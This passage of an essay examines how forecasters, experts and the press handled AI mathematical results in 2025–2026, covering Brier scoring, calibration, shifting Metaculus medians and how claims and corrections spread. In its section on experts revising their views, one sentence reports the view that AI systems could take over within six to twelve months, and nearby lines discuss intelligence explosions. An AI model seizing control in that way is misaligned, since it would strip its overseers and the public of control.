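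Separate questions would also have shown what forecasters disagreed about. Suppose a forecaster saw a 10% chance of an announcement, a 50% chance that experts would then confirm it, and a 60% chance that a journal would publish it in time. Their forecast for the combined question would be 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 3%. A reader who saw only the 3% would think the forecaster was much more doubtful about AI than they were.

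### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a probability was from the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

**Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²**

In February 2026 the Manifold market on the Riemann hypothesis gave 3% to a proof by an AI model and 20% to a proof by people and AI together. Suppose each of these is a separate forecast of an event that then happens:

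- For the 3% forecast, the score is (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94.
- For the 20% forecast, the score is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64.

Both scores are poor, though the 20% forecast has the better one. Which score applies to the Riemann proof depends on how much credit Alpöge deserves. Under this market's rules, neither counts until a prestigious journal publishes the proof.

One event can't establish that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because events with a 3% chance should happen about three times in 100. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 3% to each of 20 unrelated events still has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Critics who cite only that event will make the forecaster look poorly calibrated.

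A forecaster who says 20% may do worse in the long run than one who says 3%. If each gives the same forecast for 20 events and one event happens, their average Brier scores are 0.070 and 0.048. Lower is better, so the 3% forecaster does better despite scoring 0.94 on the event that happened. If three events happen, the averages are 0.130 and 0.142, and the 20% forecaster does better. The higher forecast scores better only if more than 11.5% of the events happen, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts.

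A single event is still some evidence. One forecast gave this event nearly seven times (20/3) the probability that the other did, so the outcome should shift a reader's trust towards the first. The degree of overconfidence also matters, but the Brier score hardly shows it for forecasts near zero. Claude's forecast of 0.05% was sixty times lower than a forecast of 3%, yet it would score 0.999, not much worse than 0.94. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate them clearly.

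A larger set of forecasts would be better evidence, but the surprises of 2026 aren't independent. One unexpectedly strong model can make dozens of forecasts fail together, much as one sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's papers. The forecasts' steady movement in one direction is more suspicious. Metaculus medians for the Riemann hypothesis went from 2059 to the 2040s and then to 2035. If forecasters could have predicted that next year's news would bring their date forward, they should have brought it forward at once. Forecasters who react too slowly would produce this pattern, but the medians may come from different questions and different people, and every piece of news may have been a surprise.

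### Believing too much and too little

People who treated the October 2025 announcement as though someone had checked it wrongly believed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. It had only found existing solutions to them.

People can also infer too much from a true result. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that real-money traders put the chance of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 at more than 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP had appeared that week. A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so it is justified only if the week's news was 19 times more likely if P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 than if it would not. Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he also thought that 5% had been too low and that the prices for 2029 and later were still too low.

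The other error is to dismiss a true claim because earlier ones failed. The failures of October 2025 were a good reason to distrust the next press release, but a poor reason to doubt the unit-distance disproof once nine mathematicians had vouched for it or improved it, and an even poorer reason to doubt the Riemann proof. When a proof checker has accepted the argument, the announcer's reputation hardly matters. In the earlier example, a check that passes one wrong solution in a million raised the probability that a solution was correct from one in 10,000 to 99%. If past failures had lowered the starting probability to one in 100,000, the same check would still raise it to about 90%.

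This second error is tempting because dismissing claims works for a long time. Someone who rejected every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been right for a century, until November 2026. The 1% forecast was just as sensible in 2024, but anyone who still used it after the summer of 2026 was relying on the record of weaker models.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, objects to people who say that of course AI can now solve Millennium problems, that nobody ever denied it, and that they will reconsider once it does something else. He compares this habit to a shell game. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved one of these problems. A dated forecast prevents this habit, because nobody can later claim to have expected something they gave a 3% chance.

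The complaint doesn't apply to everyone who rates a result as less important after seeing it. Some new information does make a result less important, as when people discovered that Erdős problem 397 had been an olympiad question. A fair test is whether the critic would have named the same weakness before knowing the outcome.

### Experts who changed their minds

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt began a social media thread to challenge predictions about AI that he considered inflated. The discussion led him to bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. In May 2026 he was one of the experts who checked the unit-distance disproof. By 10 August, when Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* appeared, he had conceded the bet. His concession is better evidence that he changed his mind than a statement of surprise would be, because he had committed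 himself in advance.

Mathematicians who specialise in the problems were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from the first days after OpenAI's October release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one result, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found nearly all the major open problems of his field on the list, about a year earlier than he had expected. Nobody outside the company had yet had time to check the claims, so these reactions are evidence of what mathematicians expected, not of whether the proofs are correct.

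Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made the most detailed public revision of a forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. He published the piece a week before the Riemann proof, so he wasn't reacting to it.

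Patel argues that a system that combines known ideas with great persistence may be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, and often value solved problems only as a means to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel also cites METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

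One weakness of the comparison is that a model searching for a proof can have every attempt checked cheaply and exactly, while a new way of training a model needs an experiment, which may be expensive and give an unclear result. Results in mathematics are therefore good evidence about well-defined problems with a reliable check, but weaker evidence about the rest of research. Patel himself quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that these systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability, which can be true even if Ord is right.

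Other people reached similar conclusions mainly from the METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people who revised their views, including the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. It also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical. One sceptic, quoted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), said that he uses AI every day in a real job and that "this is not what I am seeing at all".

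The researcher Ege Erdil still expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

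One outcome won't settle even this disagreement. If the explosion happens before 2029, the odds shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of at least 2.5; otherwise they shift towards Erdil's by at least 1.6. Both men accept that AI is improving quickly. Erdil expects that by next year it will be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### How the press carried the claims

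Most headlines about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement were careful. An aggregator's page, *OpenAI Says It Has Cracked One of Math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), lists 21 articles about it. Seven of the first ten headlines contain "says", "claims" or "apparent", including those of *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. Howlett was also cautious in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. But Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the proof as fact on the day of the announcement.

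Some outlets kept using cautious wording after the evidence no longer justified it. On 20 November, Sexton (2026), in *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help*, was right to call the news a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, and at least one publication, ponder, reported a confirmation in *The AI Riemann hypothesis proof is true, independent mathematicians confirm*. But on 27 November, EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) still described a "draft proof" under academic review. On 4 December, the summary of Forshaw (2026), *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still referred to a "claim", although the headline called it a proof.

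The proof was verified after one day, but some newspaper readers had to wait at least two weeks to learn that. Part of the reason may be that journalists have learned to wait for peer review, which is usually good advice. But readers can't tell an unchecked press release from a certified proof if journalists use the same word for both. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was more exact when it wrote on 22 October of "claimed proofs" of the Kakeya conjecture, because these came from the October release, which OpenAI had said might contain errors.

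Corrections can also mislead people who still rely on them after they are out of date. In August, many readers seem to have taken Claude's partial result for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American published an article correctly explaining that AI had not solved it. Anyone who remembered that article but missed the news in November would then have been confidently wrong.

### How claims spread on social media

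For many people, the source of a claim was whichever post reached them first. For example, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) says mathematics died either last week or the week before, and gives the source of the news as "Reddit, or Twitter, or some random blog", or perhaps Alpöge's own letter. It adds that the claim "could have been pre-IPO", but Anthropic had gone public the day before the release.

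Mathematicians often heard the news the same way. Wu woke up on the last day of a Chinese holiday to many messages with the same PDF attached, and had to ask where it came from. His feeds soon filled with discussion, with some people still insisting that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important.

Even experts' comments left out important details. Henry Wilton complained on Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared the failure rates of its attempts. The company had in fact said that it tried about 4,000 problems, and had published some statistics about them. Wilton may have wanted a full list, which would be a fair demand, but his comment would have led readers to think that no figure existed.

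A true result can also spread quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, recounts that the Jacobian counterexample appeared on a Sunday afternoon in July, during the football World Cup final, and that others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Many people therefore learned of the claim and its confirmation together, which reduces the risk of their missing a later correction.

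It is much harder to say whether corrections reach the people who saw the original claim. No study seems to have followed the same readers from an AI company's mathematical claim to its correction. After Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems disappeared in October 2025, it could no longer mislead new readers, but its earlier readers received no notice. Bloom's and Hassabis's criticism attracted a lot of attention, possibly from a different audience.

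View counts don't show how many of the people who saw a claim also saw its correction. Suppose a million people see a claim and 300,000 see the correction, but only 100,000 of these had seen the claim. Comparing the totals would make it look as if the correction reached nearly a third of the claim's audience, when it reached only 10%. A social media company could measure the overlap directly, since it has records of which accounts saw each post. Researchers could at least survey people about what they remember of the claim and whether they think it is still true.

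### The next generation of mathematicians

On Proofs and Prompts, Henry Bradford wrote that his greatest worry was for the next generation of mathematicians. Learning to contribute to the subject takes a lot of time and effort, and he feared that bright young people might no longer have enough reason to do it.

A survey could measure how many young mathematicians share this worry, but answers collected before OpenAI's release on 6 October would not reflect reactions to the 722 manuscripts or the Riemann proof, even if the survey was published weeks later.

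A survey would also exaggerate the worry if worried people were more willing to answer. At Caltech, for example, students planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would use AI to attack open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. An organiser told Quanta Magazine that about 2,000 mathematicians had signed, and that another 2,000 people had applied to compete or judge. A survey of only the signers would have given a very different picture of what mathematicians think about AI than a survey of only the applicants.
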